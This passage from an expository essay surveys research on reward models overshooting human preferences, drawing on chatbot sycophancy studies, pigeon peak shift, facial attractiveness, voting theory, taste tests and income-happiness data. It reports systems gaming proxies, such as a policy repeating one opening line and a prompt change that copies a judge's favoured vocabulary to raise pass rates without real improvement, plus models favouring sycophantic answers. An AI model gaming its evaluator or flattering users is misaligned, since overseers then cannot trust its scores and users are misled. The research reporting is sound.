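If a reward model's errors lie outside its training data, its accuracy on ordinary pairs may be a poor guide to its value in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested this in creative writing, using language models as judges. Some judges wrote only a verdict, and others reasoned first. They learned from the choices of a 32-billion-parameter reference model, which was trained on Reddit votes for stories and agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of new pairs. The judges then trained policies by online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to compare.

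On pairs of human-written stories, the judges that reasoned agreed with the reference more often than the verdict-only judges at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained by the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak Elo, a rating based on wins and losses, as in chess. Policies trained by judges that reasoned also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 Elo points compared with 60 for those trained by verdict-only judges.

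In one run, a policy trained by a reasoning judge peaked at 803 and ended at 501. A policy whose judge had received no special training ended at 542. A judge's accuracy did not always predict how good a policy it would train, even between versions of the same judge. A version that was 79.2 per cent accurate trained a better policy than a later one that was 82.3 per cent accurate. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the reasoning may not be to blame.

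Quality did not fall in every run. With reasoning judges, the two smallest policies were still near their peak when the records ended, while the largest peaked about a quarter of the way through. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly matters, but they measured the peak by KL divergence and Raychev and colleagues measured it by training steps, so the results don't necessarily conflict. A looser penalty also helped within the range tested, with the weakest of five settings giving the highest reference rating, 1,122 compared with 357 for the strongest.

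### What a falling reference score does not show

When the reference score falls while the proxy score rises, the proxy has stopped tracking the reference. This doesn't show that people have had enough of anything. In these experiments a higher reference score always counts as better, and it would have kept rising if researchers had optimised it directly, as Khalaf and colleagues note for an ideal case.

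Suppose the soup program is cooking for A, who enjoys every addition of salt. The better soups in the ranking were also darker, so the program raises both salt and colour until it burns the onions. A's ratings rise and then fall, even though A would still like more salt. If the program instead cooks for B, who likes 0.7 per cent salt best, and changes only the salt, B's ratings also rise and then fall. The two curves can look identical, and only a test that varies the salt alone would show whether the ratings fell because the soup was too salty.

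The reference's ratings can also differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between the labels and human intentions, such as when people choose an answer that only looks right. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94 per cent of the stories from the verdict-only judge's policy, at its highest-rated point, began with the same line. A human reader would probably have tired of that line, but the reference, which compares two stories at a time, rated the policy highly. A different model, asked to choose between the two kinds of policy, picked the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, or about half. Part of the original advantage may therefore reflect biases specific to the reference.

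A proxy score can also rise while performance on the task stays the same. Wahi describes an automatic change to a prompt that made a system copy the vocabulary a judge favoured. The judge's pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

### Extending a feature that nobody cared about

The program burned the onions because it extrapolated the wrong feature. Salt and colour rose together in the examples, and the program kept increasing both. The same thing happened in Pong, where better play was associated with longer games only among losing players. Statisticians call features that vary together in this way confounded.

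Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made an early systematic study of this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They found that learners misidentified the reward more often when the examples contained irrelevant features, when the stated preferences were noisy, and when the learner could see only part of the situation. Optimising the wrong reward then moved the policy into situations unlike the training examples, where it collected a high learned reward and a low true one. An irrelevant feature may do little harm while it stays correlated with what people want, but optimisation breaks the correlation because the policy can increase the feature without producing more of what people want.

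In language models, the confounded features are often stylistic. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model write two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, differing mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models.

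The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4 per cent of pairs overall, and on more than half of those that tested jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose the option with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36).

People shared some of the reward models' preferences. The reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5 per cent of the time, human judges chose it about as often, and the two disagreed only about 13 per cent of the time. The reward models chose the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did, but general-purpose language models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

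Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the reward models' preferences in 2,500 of their training pairs. When only one answer in a pair used jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4 per cent of the time. Jargon was less popular when the researchers isolated it, as one would expect if it had tended to appear alongside something else people liked, such as expertise. A small imbalance in the data seems to have become a much stronger preference in the models. The experiment tested only one amount of each feature, so it doesn't show how the models would score an answer that was nothing but jargon.

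### Separating values from surface features

With real data, researchers rarely know exactly which features occur together. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) deliberately makes features occur together. In its example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of these doctors happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that has learned what the patient values would next recommend a specialist who explains things well, while one that has learned the coincidence would recommend a family doctor who doesn't.

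In the benchmark, a language model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user who always prefers options that combine a particular value with a particular surface feature. For example, the user might always pick an option that combines avoiding harm with formal language over one that combines justice with informal language. The test then swaps the surface features, and the model must predict whether the user will follow the value or the style. Human raters had confirmed that the surface features were shallow and that the options expressed the intended combinations.

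Nine models followed the deeper value only 30 per cent of the time on average, and none reached 50 per cent. Larger models did slightly worse. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25 per cent, apparently because they kept mentioning the surface features in their reasoning. Explicitly telling them to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 33 per cent.

These results show a tendency more than an error, because value and style predict the user's choices equally well in the examples, and nothing there proves that the user cared about the value. A learner with no preference for either would score 50 per cent. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always reasonable, and their checks with people don't show how often a person would infer the value from the same examples. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also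 well over a year old. Still, a learner that favours style when the evidence is balanced will tend to extend the style beyond the examples.

### Would more varied data cure it?

More data helped in the experiments of Gao and colleagues and of Aouad and colleagues, though slowly. But more examples don't help a learner discard a confounded feature if they contain the same coincidence as the earlier ones. In the Deep Value Benchmark, the models followed the value 31 per cent of the time after 5 examples and 30 per cent after 40.

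The new examples have to separate the features, or cover the answers that the policy has begun to give. Developers can collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues calculated from their reinforcement learning curve that splitting the same distance d into k such rounds would add βd log k to the final reference score. They assumed that the curve's coefficients, α and β, stay the same in every round, and did not run the experiment.

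Bharadwaj and colleagues tested examples that separate features. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, rewrote the losing answer to exaggerate it, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The improvement was 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length.

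So the reply is partly right, but the method works only for features that someone has thought to test, and it can overcorrect. Disagreement between the reward models and people rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. The reward models had already favoured structure about as much as people did, and sycophancy somewhat less. Every new pair labelled the answer with more of the feature as worse, so the reward models learned that less was better and came to favour both features too little.

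## When do people and animals prefer an exaggerated version?

Pigeons, like reward models, learn a direction of preference from the difference between two examples, but they don't extend it very far beyond those examples. The psychologist Hanson found this in pigeon experiments published in 1957 and 1959.

Hanson gave pigeons food, at unpredictable intervals, for pecking at a key lit with green light of 550 nanometres (nm). At other times the key showed a slightly yellower light, and pecking at it earned nothing. After the birds had learned the difference, Hanson tested them on a range of colours. Other birds, trained only on the rewarded light, pecked most at 550 nm. Staddon, in *Stimulus Control and Performance*, describes a group whose unrewarded light was 570 nm. These birds pecked most at around 540 nm, a colour that had never earned them food. Psychologists call this peak shift, meaning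 that the strongest response moves past the rewarded example, away from the unrewarded one.

Hanson's birds with an unrewarded light of 560 nm also strongly preferred 540 nm to 550 nm, but their pecking declined sharply at 530 nm and below, as Livesey and McLaren (2009) point out in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*. A program that fitted a straight line to the two training lights would instead have predicted more pecking at 530 nm than at 540 nm, and still more at 500 nm.

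### Two overlapping curves

Kenneth Spence had proposed an explanation in 1937. Training gives the animal a tendency to respond to the rewarded example, and this tendency spreads to similar examples, fading as they become less similar. Training also gives it a tendency not to respond to the unrewarded example, which spreads in the same way. The animal's behaviour depends on the difference between the two. Staddon writes each tendency as a bell curve, so that, leaving out a constant,

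response to wavelength u = A₁ × exp(−(u − 550)²/D) − A₂ × exp(−(u − 570)²/D)

where A₁ and A₂ set the heights of the curves and D sets their width. Here is what happens if both heights are 100 and D is 400, which are invented values:

| Wavelength | Tendency to respond | Tendency not to respond | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 570 nm (unrewarded) | 37 | 100 | −63 |
| 560 nm | 78 | 78 | 0 |
| 550 nm (rewarded) | 100 | 37 | 63 |
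| 540 nm | 78 | 11 | 67 |
| 530 nm | 37 | 2 | 35 |

Moving from 550 to 540 nm lowers the tendency to respond by 22 points and the tendency not to respond by 26, so the bird pecks slightly more. Moving on to 530 nm lowers the first by another 41 points and the second by only 9, so it pecks less. By 510 nm the difference between them is down to 2. Both tendencies fade with distance from the training lights, so the difference has to fade as well. The bird therefore prefers a colour it has never been rewarded for, even though it hasn't learned that shorter wavelengths are better.

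If there are unrewarded examples on both sides of the rewarded one, the two tendencies not to respond should cancel out and the peak should stay where it is. For example, a learner that has tasted both something too salty and something too bland has no reason to overshoot in either direction. *When time matters*, a study of conditioning, used this arrangement and found no shift.

Peak shift also depends on how the animal is trained. According to Staddon, it disappears if the animal sees only the rewarded light for an hour a day over several days and then only the unrewarded one, instead of the two alternating. It can be weak even under favourable conditions. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, bumblebees trained on two colours visited the rewarded colour about as often as a new colour that was further from the unrewarded one.

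### When people find a rule

People often extrapolate as the straight-line program would. Livesey and McLaren list experiments in which people learned to sort sounds into two categories by pitch, weights by heaviness, or lights by brightness. They were most accurate at the extremes of the range, furthest from the examples they had trained on. Presumably they had noticed a rule, such as "the brighter ones go on the left", which is easiest to apply to a very bright light.

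Livesey and McLaren tried to make such a rule hard to find. They trained 32 people at Cambridge to press one key for a green square and another for a very slightly bluer one. They put trials with complicated patterns in between so that nobody could compare the greens directly. By the end of training, people were right only about 67 per cent of the time. The participants then sorted 15 colours, from greenish yellow to greenish blue, without feedback.

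At first their accuracy followed a curve like the pigeons', peaking a little beyond the training colours. As the test went on, it came to rise steadily towards the extremes. A second experiment gave the same result and linked the early peak to people who could not say how the two greens differed. Seeing a wider range of colours during the test seems to have taught them the rule.

People can also switch back. Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, showed people groups of coloured circles that differed in hue and size, and told them to attend to one or the other. Accuracy kept rising towards the extremes in the group that could use its rule throughout the test, but peaked and then fell in the group that could use its rule on only half the trials. In the second group, the pattern on each trial depended on whether the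 rule had worked on the previous trial.

Lee and Livesey note that a steady rise could also occur if Spence's curves are very wide. The peak may then lie beyond the last colour tested, so a curve that eventually falls seems to keep rising. No one can tell it from a curve that never falls by looking at the results alone, just as no one could tell from the cook's ranking of three soups whether the ideal soup was saltier than all of them.

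These experiments are weaker evidence for the more-is-better assumption than they may seem, because participants were sorting, not choosing what they liked. Someone can be certain that a soup with 5 per cent salt belongs with the saltier soups and still refuse to eat it.

### Supernormal stimuli

Ethologists, who study how animals behave in natural conditions, found something similar in responses that animals do not have to learn. In the best-known example, Niko Tinbergen described an oystercatcher trying to sit on an artificial egg much larger than its own. A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated version that draws a stronger response than the natural one.

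Ghirlanda and Enquist's *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* describes a general pattern in both innate and learned behaviour: most changes to a familiar stimulus weaken the response, but certain changes, which produce supernormal stimuli, strengthen it. Their *A century of generalization* (2003) reviews evidence from insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and finds no difference in principle between supernormal stimuli and peak shift.

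How far the response keeps growing depends on what changes in the stimulus. Some changes, such as a different wavelength, rearrange a constant amount of stimulation on the sense organs. Ghirlanda and Enquist found that responses to these changes peak close to the familiar example and are not much stronger at the peak than at the example itself. Other changes, such as a louder sound, increase the amount of stimulation. The response to these often keeps rising, and some new stimuli draw a considerably stronger response than familiar ones.

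People do not always prefer a more intense stimulus. A stronger salt solution stimulates the tongue more, but the Japanese tasters liked extra salt only up to a point. A strong response also doesn't mean that the animal benefits. An oystercatcher gains nothing from sitting on an artificial egg, however strongly the egg attracts it.

### How far can a face be exaggerated?

When researchers blend photographs of many faces, people usually find the result more attractive than the original faces. In 1990 Langlois and Roggman took this to mean that an attractive face is simply an average one. On this view the average face is an ideal point, and exaggerating any difference from it should make a face less attractive.

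Perrett, May and Yoshikawa (1994), in *Facial shape and judgements of female attractiveness*, tested this by making one composite from a whole sample of women's faces and another from only the most attractive ones. People preferred the second. The researchers then exaggerated the difference in shape between the two composites:

new face = average + k × (attractive composite − average)

With k at 1 this gives the attractive composite, and with k above 1 it goes further in the same direction. People preferred the exaggerated face to the attractive composite. (Zheng and colleagues' method for extrapolating language models applies the same formula to a model's parameters, with k equal to 1 + α.)

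This is good evidence that the average is not the ideal, but the exaggerated face may not have been outside the range of the examples. The composite is an average of the attractive faces, so roughly half of them probably differed from the overall average by more than it did, at least along this one direction. A modest exaggeration of the composite could therefore still be well within the range of the original faces. People may have been choosing a shape like those of the better half of the attractive faces, rather than one more extreme than any of them.

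*Averageness, Exaggeration, and Facial Attractiveness* (1996) tested a different kind of exaggeration, using a program that draws caricatures by enlarging whatever makes a particular face unlike the average. Faces became more attractive as they moved towards the average, and the caricatures were not attractive. This doesn't contradict Perrett and colleagues, because a caricature exaggerates every peculiarity of a face, including those that nobody finds appealing. If someone's nose is slightly long, the caricature makes it very long. The result rules out the idea that people like exaggeration for its own sake, but it doesn't show what would happen with a very large k.

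Even with a theory, it can be hard to predict which direction of exaggeration people will prefer. *Effects of sexual dimorphism on facial attractiveness* (1998) started from the idea that exaggerating the differences between the sexes should make women's faces look younger and more fertile and men's faces look more dominant and healthy, and so make both more attractive. Each participant chose the most attractive face from a continuous series that ran from more feminine to more masculine. People preferred more feminine shapes in women's faces, as predicted, but also in men's faces, contrary to the prediction. Although the difference between men's and women's faces was easy to measure, exaggerating it did not make men's faces more attractive.

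### Do voters want someone who goes further than they do?

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether voters have ideal points or directions. According to proximity theory, which goes back to work by Anthony Downs in 1957, voters prefer the candidate whose position is closest to their own. According to directional theory, which Rabinowitz and Macdonald proposed in 1989, voters see an issue as having two sides and want a candidate who takes their side strongly. If v is the voter's position, c the candidate's, and N the neutral point between the sides, the two theories can be written as

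proximity: utility = −(v − c)²

directional: utility = (v − N) × (c − N)

Suppose the scale runs from −5 to 5 with the neutral point at 0, and a voter is at 2:

| Candidate's position | Proximity | Directional |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −9 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | −4 | 8 |

The proximity voter likes the candidate at 2 best, while the directional voter prefers the one at 4. These voters correspond to cook B and cook A, respectively. Supporters of directional theory say that more is better only within a "region of acceptability", and that voters may reject a candidate outside it as too extreme.

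With the neutral point at 0, the proximity formula expands to 2vc − v² − c². The v² term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the choice, and vc is the directional utility. The two theories therefore differ only in c², a penalty that grows as the candidate becomes more extreme. If one candidate is at −3 and the other at 3, the penalties are equal and both theories predict the same vote.

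By 2008, more than 50 journal articles, using polls from over 20 countries, had tried to settle the matter. Tomz and Van Houweling (2008), in *Candidate Positioning and Voter Choice*, explain why they could not. The usual survey used a seven-point scale, which allows 196 arrangements of a voter and two candidates. Only two of these provide a strong and uncontroversial test, such as when a voter at 5 has to choose between candidates at 5 and 6. Real candidates also choose positions they expect to win votes, so they rarely take the ones that would distinguish the theories. Finally, surveys usually asked voters where the candidates stood, and voters tend to attribute agreeable positions to candidates they already like, perhaps for their charisma or competence. This can make either theory look better than it is. *Direction Versus Proximity* (2009) likewise judges many survey-based tests inconclusive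 and uses experiments instead.

A third possibility was discounting. Elected politicians seldom achieve everything they promise, so a voter may support a candidate who promises more than the voter wants. Suppose current policy is at −2, a voter wants it at 2, and the voter expects any winner to move it only halfway to what was promised. A candidate at 2 would bring policy to 0, and a candidate at 5 would bring it to 1.5. The voter chooses the candidate at 5 because 1.5 is closer to 2, even though the voter doesn't want a policy beyond 2.

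Tomz and Van Houweling designed an experiment to separate the three rules. In 2005 and 2006 they asked a representative sample of American adults to place themselves on a scale from −5 to 5 for federal health care policy. They then showed each person two candidates, named only A and B, and asked which one the person preferred on this issue. They chose the candidates' positions based on each person's own position; random positions would have produced a useful test only 3 per cent of the time. Afterwards they asked where current policy stood.

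There were 1,045 informative choices. In each, one candidate was closer to the voter, and the table shows how often people chose the other one:

| Rules that favour the more distant candidate | Chose that candidate | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 464 |
| Directional only | 25.7% | 261 |
| Directional and discounting | 44.7% | 320 |

The first row gives an estimate of e, the rate at which people choose a candidate by mistake. If a share d of voters follow the directional rule and everyone makes mistakes at this rate, the second row should equal e + d(1 − 2e), which gives a d of 14.7 per cent. The same calculation applied to the difference between the second and third rows gives 27.6 per cent for discounting, which leaves 57.7 per cent who follow the proximity rule.

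So most people wanted the candidate nearest to them. A learner that saw only the votes could easily have overestimated how many people did not, because discounters and directional voters both sometimes choose the more extreme candidate. Once policy reached the level that a discounter at 2 wanted, that voter would stop supporting the candidate at 5, while a directional voter would continue to.

Even candidates at the ends of the scale did not seem too extreme for the directional voters, since the results hardly changed when Tomz and Van Houweling left out every choice that involved a candidate at −5 or 5. These voters made up an estimated 25.2 per cent of strong partisans but only 2.9 per cent of independents.

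The percentages come from one issue, with no party labels or personalities to influence the choice. Tomz and Van Houweling suggest that directional voting may be more common on moral questions that people see as having two sides. The calculation assumes that each voter follows a single rule. If people mix the rules instead, at least 14.7 per cent give some weight to direction.

Across pigeons, faces and votes, going somewhat beyond the examples often gets a better response, including from animals and people who would reject a bigger step. Hanson's birds preferred 540 nm to 550 nm, so an experimenter who tested only those two wavelengths might have thought the result confirmed that shorter was better. A test at 530 nm would have shown a sharp drop in responses.

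## When have people had enough?

The drop in pecking at 530 nm is the kind of decline people mean when they say they have had too much. They also use "satiation" for two milder patterns. The gains from having more can shrink without ever reaching zero, or they can stop and leave a plateau.

The difference matters for the soup program. Take three of the curves that fitted the same choices up to level 3, where the last step added half a unit of utility, and suppose the program goes to level 10, which is 2 per cent salt.

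| Above level 3, the cook's utility | Change from level 3 to level 10 |
|---|---|
| keeps rising, each step worth half the last | +0.50 |
| rises slightly to 3.5 and then stays flat | +0.06 |
| peaks at 3.5 and then falls (cook B) | −10.5 |

With shrinking gains, the more-is-better assumption is true, but acting on it for long is wasteful because almost 90 per cent of the remaining gain comes in the next three levels. If the cook lost 0.1 units for each level of salt, the program should stop at level 5. With a plateau, the assumption is strictly false because extra salt stops adding value. The preference is still monotone, though, so the program wastes salt without spoiling the soup. The soup gets worse only if the preference has a peak and the program adds salt past it.

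### What economists mean by non-satiation

The non-satiation that economists assume when they study purchases sounds like a claim that more is always better. The usual version, local non-satiation, is much weaker. It requires that for every basket of goods x, and every distance ε above zero, there is a basket y with

|y − x| < ε and u(y) > u(x)

For any basket, some slightly different basket is better. Economists use this to show that shoppers spend their whole budget. If a shopper had money left over, every basket close enough to the chosen one would be affordable, including a better one.

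Under the definition, the better basket can contain more or less of any given good. Cook B always wants more money and so meets the condition at every basket, but would still pay to have salt removed from a soup at level 5. Even a person who values money and dislikes every grain of salt meets the condition.

If salt were the only good, a peak at 3.5 would violate local non-satiation only at the peak, because at every other level a small step towards 3.5 is an improvement. A plateau would violate it all along the flat part. So local non-satiation comes closer to ruling out a plateau, where extra salt does no harm, than a peak, beyond which extra salt makes things worse.

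### Unfolding a ranking

Coombs's unfolding theory, which places people and items on one line, offers a way to find peaks from rankings alone if several people rank the same items. The salt scale can be thought of as a strip of paper with the soups marked on it. If the strip is folded at a person's ideal point, the soups appear in that person's order of preference, reading outwards from the fold. A researcher who has only the rankings tries to unfold them by finding a single strip that could have produced them all.

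There are six ways to rank three soups, numbered here in order of saltiness. If each taster has an ideal level of salt and prefers soups closer to it, only four rankings can occur: 1-2-3, 2-1-3, 2-3-1 and 3-2-1, with the best soup first. Nobody ranks the middle soup last, because one of the other two is always further from the taster's ideal. If a third of the tasters did rank it last, the researcher would know that a single salt scale doesn't explain their preferences.

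If preferences are monotone, meaning that more salt is always better or always worse, the only possible rankings are 3-2-1 and 1-2-3. Anyone who consistently puts the middle soup first must therefore have a peak between the two ends. The cook's ranking, 3-2-1, could come from either a monotone preference or a peaked one. Other people's peaks show that a soup can be too salty, which is a reason to suspect that the cook has a peak too, but they don't show where the cook's peak is.

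### Soup, oil and chocolate pudding

Taste researchers can simply serve people more than they are likely to want. In *Effects of Salt and Fat Combinations on Taste Preference and Perception*, 49 people tasted tomato soup with five amounts of salt and four amounts of oil. They liked the soups with 0.25 and 0.5 per cent salt most, followed by 1 per cent, 0.04 per cent and then 2 per cent. Each step down in this ranking was statistically significant, so the results directly support both the rise in liking as salt increased and the fall that followed.

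Oil produced a different curve. Soups with no oil, 5 per cent and 10 per cent were equally pleasant, but soup with 20 per cent was less pleasant. Someone who tested only the first three would have reported a plateau and missed the drop at 20 per cent.

The existence of the salt peak was clearer than its position. A curve fitted to the ratings put the best amount of salt at 0.24 per cent. But when the tasters ranked five soups without oil, with 0.25 to 1 per cent salt, the most common favourite was the one with 0.5 per cent. When the soups had 20 per cent oil, the tasters' favourites were spread evenly over the range.

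People in the same group can show different patterns. Spinelli, Prescott and colleagues (2021), in *Phenol-Rich Food Acceptability*, gave 1,208 Italians a bitter chocolate pudding at four sugar levels, from 38 to 233 grams per kilogram. Liking kept rising with sugar for 39 per cent of them, levelled off for 41 per cent, and peaked and then fell for 21 per cent. A program trained on everyone's rankings would probably favour the sweetest pudding, which about a fifth of the people found too sweet. Liking might also peak for the 39 per cent, at a sugar level higher than any in the study.

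Plain sugar water gives a different mix. *Quantifying Sweet Taste Liker Phenotypes* sorted 146 people by how they rated sugar solutions. Half followed an inverted U, 31.5 per cent liked even a very strong solution, and 18.5 per cent disliked it. The two studies sorted people by different rules, so the shares aren't strictly comparable, but no single curve described everyone in either study.

### How friendly should a chatbot be?

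Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used a steering vector to vary Llama 3.1 70B's relationship-seeking behaviour across five strengths. At −1 the model was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. At 1 it joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and confided in the user.

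The two trials involved 3,534 British adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 talked to it in a single session and answered more questions about a month later. The researchers randomly assigned each person a strength, a type of topic (emotional and personal matters or British policy debates), and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. After each conversation, people in the main trial rated the model from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was.

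Averaged over the month, people rated the relationship-seeking versions (0.5 and 1) 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones (−0.5 and −1). The difference in helpfulness was only 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. But people preferred the moderate version (0.5) to the strongest one (1). The moderate version also led to the most attachment and the strongest wish for AI companionship in future.

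In other steering experiments, strong steering made the text incoherent, which alone could make preference peak. Kirk and colleagues checked for this with another 297 people, who saw steadily more relationship-seeking as the strength rose but no significant trend in coherence. But the vector also raised the model's score on tests of sycophancy, from 36.9 per cent at strength −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at 1.5. Some people who disliked the strongest version may therefore have been reacting to flattery rather than friendliness.

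Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median model from 2025 matched a steering strength of 0.28. A developer who started at that strength and made a model friendlier would see ratings improve up to about 0.5, and those comparisons would give no sign of a decline. The slightly higher ratings for friendlier conversations in the PRISM-X trial fit this pattern.

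### The twentieth conversation

People can have too much of something at once, or have it too often. Kirk and colleagues call the amount in each conversation the dose, and the number of conversations the exposure. Someone might find a very friendly model overbearing within a minute, or enjoy a moderately friendly one on the first day and be bored with it by the fourth week.

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19, which comes to about 3.2 and 3.6 points over the 19 further sessions. So people tiring of the relationship-seeking models explains only about half of the change, and people warming to the relationship-avoiding ones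 explains the rest. Ratings of helpfulness did not converge in this way.

The appeal of emotional topics also wore off. At first, people who discussed them rated the model 3.9 points more likeable than people who discussed policy did. This advantage shrank by about 0.2 points a session, which would leave almost nothing by the end of the month.

The two kinds of satiation, from too high a dose and from repeated exposure, break different parts of the more-is-better assumption. Past the best dose, value falls as the feature increases. With repeated exposure, the feature can stay the same, but people are no longer in the situation in which they gave their ratings. Comparing more doses in first conversations would help a developer find the best dose for a first conversation, but it would not show how people feel about that dose a month later.

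The best dose may also change with exposure. Leaving out the other terms, the curve that Kirk and colleagues fitted has the form

rating = aλ − bλ² − cλ³

where λ is the steering strength and a, b and c are positive. It peaks where a = 2bλ + 3cλ². In their model only a changes from session to session, and for engagement it shrinks, so the peak has to move to a lower strength. People would then want a less friendly model after a month than on the first day. This conclusion depends on the form of the curve, which allows the effect of dose to change over time in only that one way.

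Kirk and colleagues infer that short-term preferences, the kind developers usually train on, overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking in the long run. Their results support this well for engagement, where the friendlier models' advantage was nearly three times as large in the first session as in the last. People still found those models more engaging in the twentieth session, so the early ratings were right about the direction. The researchers also suggest that training on such ratings may explain why current models are already so sociable. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training one model on early ratings and another on late ones.

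Liking is also only one measure of whether people have had enough. Each week, people rated how sad they were that their conversations had finished. Sadness rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with friendlier models, although most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. About 23 per cent of participants came to like their model less but became sadder to leave it. A month with a relationship-seeking model had no discernible effect on people's emotional or social health. A developer who counted returning users might conclude that people wanted more, even though their ratings showed they were getting tired of the model.

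### Five degrees of agreement

Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, studied a related feature, how far an assistant takes the user's side. They wrote descriptions of conflicts at work and in private life, some about a task or decision and others about a strained relationship. Each came with replies at five levels:

- critical, which challenges the user's view
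- neutral, which neither supports nor opposes it
- affirmative, which gives polite and limited support
- sycophantic, which praises the user and takes their side
- hyper-sycophantic, which glorifies the user's view

One group of 501 people read conflicts from private life and another of 502 read conflicts from work, and both rated the replies on seven-point scales. They noticed the increasing flattery, especially between the affirmative and sycophantic levels. How much they trusted the assistant and how competent they found it rose from the critical level to the neutral or affirmative one, then fell as the replies became sycophantic. The fall was clearest for conflicts at work and conflicts about tasks.

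Warmth mostly followed a similar course and peaked at the affirmative level. In private conflicts about relationships, however, it fell at the sycophantic level and rose again at the hyper-sycophantic one. Neither a monotone preference nor a single ideal point can produce that pattern. A learner that had correctly found the peak from the first four levels would have been wrong about the fifth. Yu and Rau suggest that when a conflict is emotional, people may take very strong support as comfort, even if it is also flattery.

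Two features of the design limit the comparison with salt. Participants judged replies to someone else's problem, and people may be more forgiving of flattery about their own. The five levels are also not equal steps along one scale, because moving from critical to neutral removes a challenge, while moving from sycophantic to hyper-sycophantic adds praise.

### Does happiness stop rising with income?

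A plateau or peak can also result from how researchers measure or analyse their data. In the best-known case, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers worked together to explain the disagreement.

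They traced the plateau partly to the questions. The 2010 study used yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether the person had felt a lot of enjoyment. At high incomes, people gave 89 per cent of the possible positive answers, so the scores had little room to rise, a problem known as a ceiling effect. The answers could show whether people were happy, but not how happy the happy people were. A reward model trained on five-star ratings could learn a false plateau in the same way if most good answers get five stars.

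Killingsworth's data came from 33,391 employed Americans, who rated how they felt on a continuous scale whenever their phones prompted them. In the joint analysis, happiness levelled off above $100,000 only among roughly the least happy 15 to 20 per cent at each income. It kept rising at about the same rate with the logarithm of income in the middle of the distribution, and rose faster among the happiest 30 per cent.

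The joint analysis, which took its $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study, did not settle the matter. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, estimated the threshold from the data and found a plateau above about $200,000 at every level of happiness examined. But incomes were grouped, and only three groups lie above that threshold. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, fitted flexible curves without assuming a threshold and found only weak evidence of levelling off, even among the unhappiest. Data were sparse above $200,000, where the curves might flatten.

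Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, make the more basic objection that the data compare different people with different incomes, so they don't show what would happen to an unhappy person who got a raise. The unhappiest people at one income may also differ in kind from the unhappiest at another.

Some of the confusion comes from how slowly a logarithm rises. Killingsworth and colleagues report that median happiness differed by about 5 points out of 100 between incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. If happiness follows the logarithm of income, each doubling of income corresponds to about 1.2 points. Doubling an income of $15,000 takes an extra $15,000, but doubling $250,000 takes an extra $250,000. On an ordinary graph of happiness against dollars, the curve therefore looks almost flat at high incomes, although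 it never stops rising.

People's judgements of their lives as a whole may keep rising at even higher incomes. *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (2013) found that well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, both between and within countries, with no sign of satiation. According to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024), Killingsworth later found average life satisfaction of 5.5 to 6 out of 7 among people worth millions or billions of dollars, compared with about 4.6 among people earning around $100,000. Even the original claim was that daily happiness levels off with income, not that it falls. If that had been right, chasing a higher income for the sake of daily happiness would have been wasteful, but the income itself would have done no harm.

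### Curves that turn down by themselves

Researchers who suspect a peak often fit a quadratic,

y = ax + bx²

and report an inverted U if b is negative and statistically significant. Simonsohn (2018), in *Two Lines*, shows that this can be wrong every time. A significant b shows that the relationship bends, but a relationship can bend without turning down.

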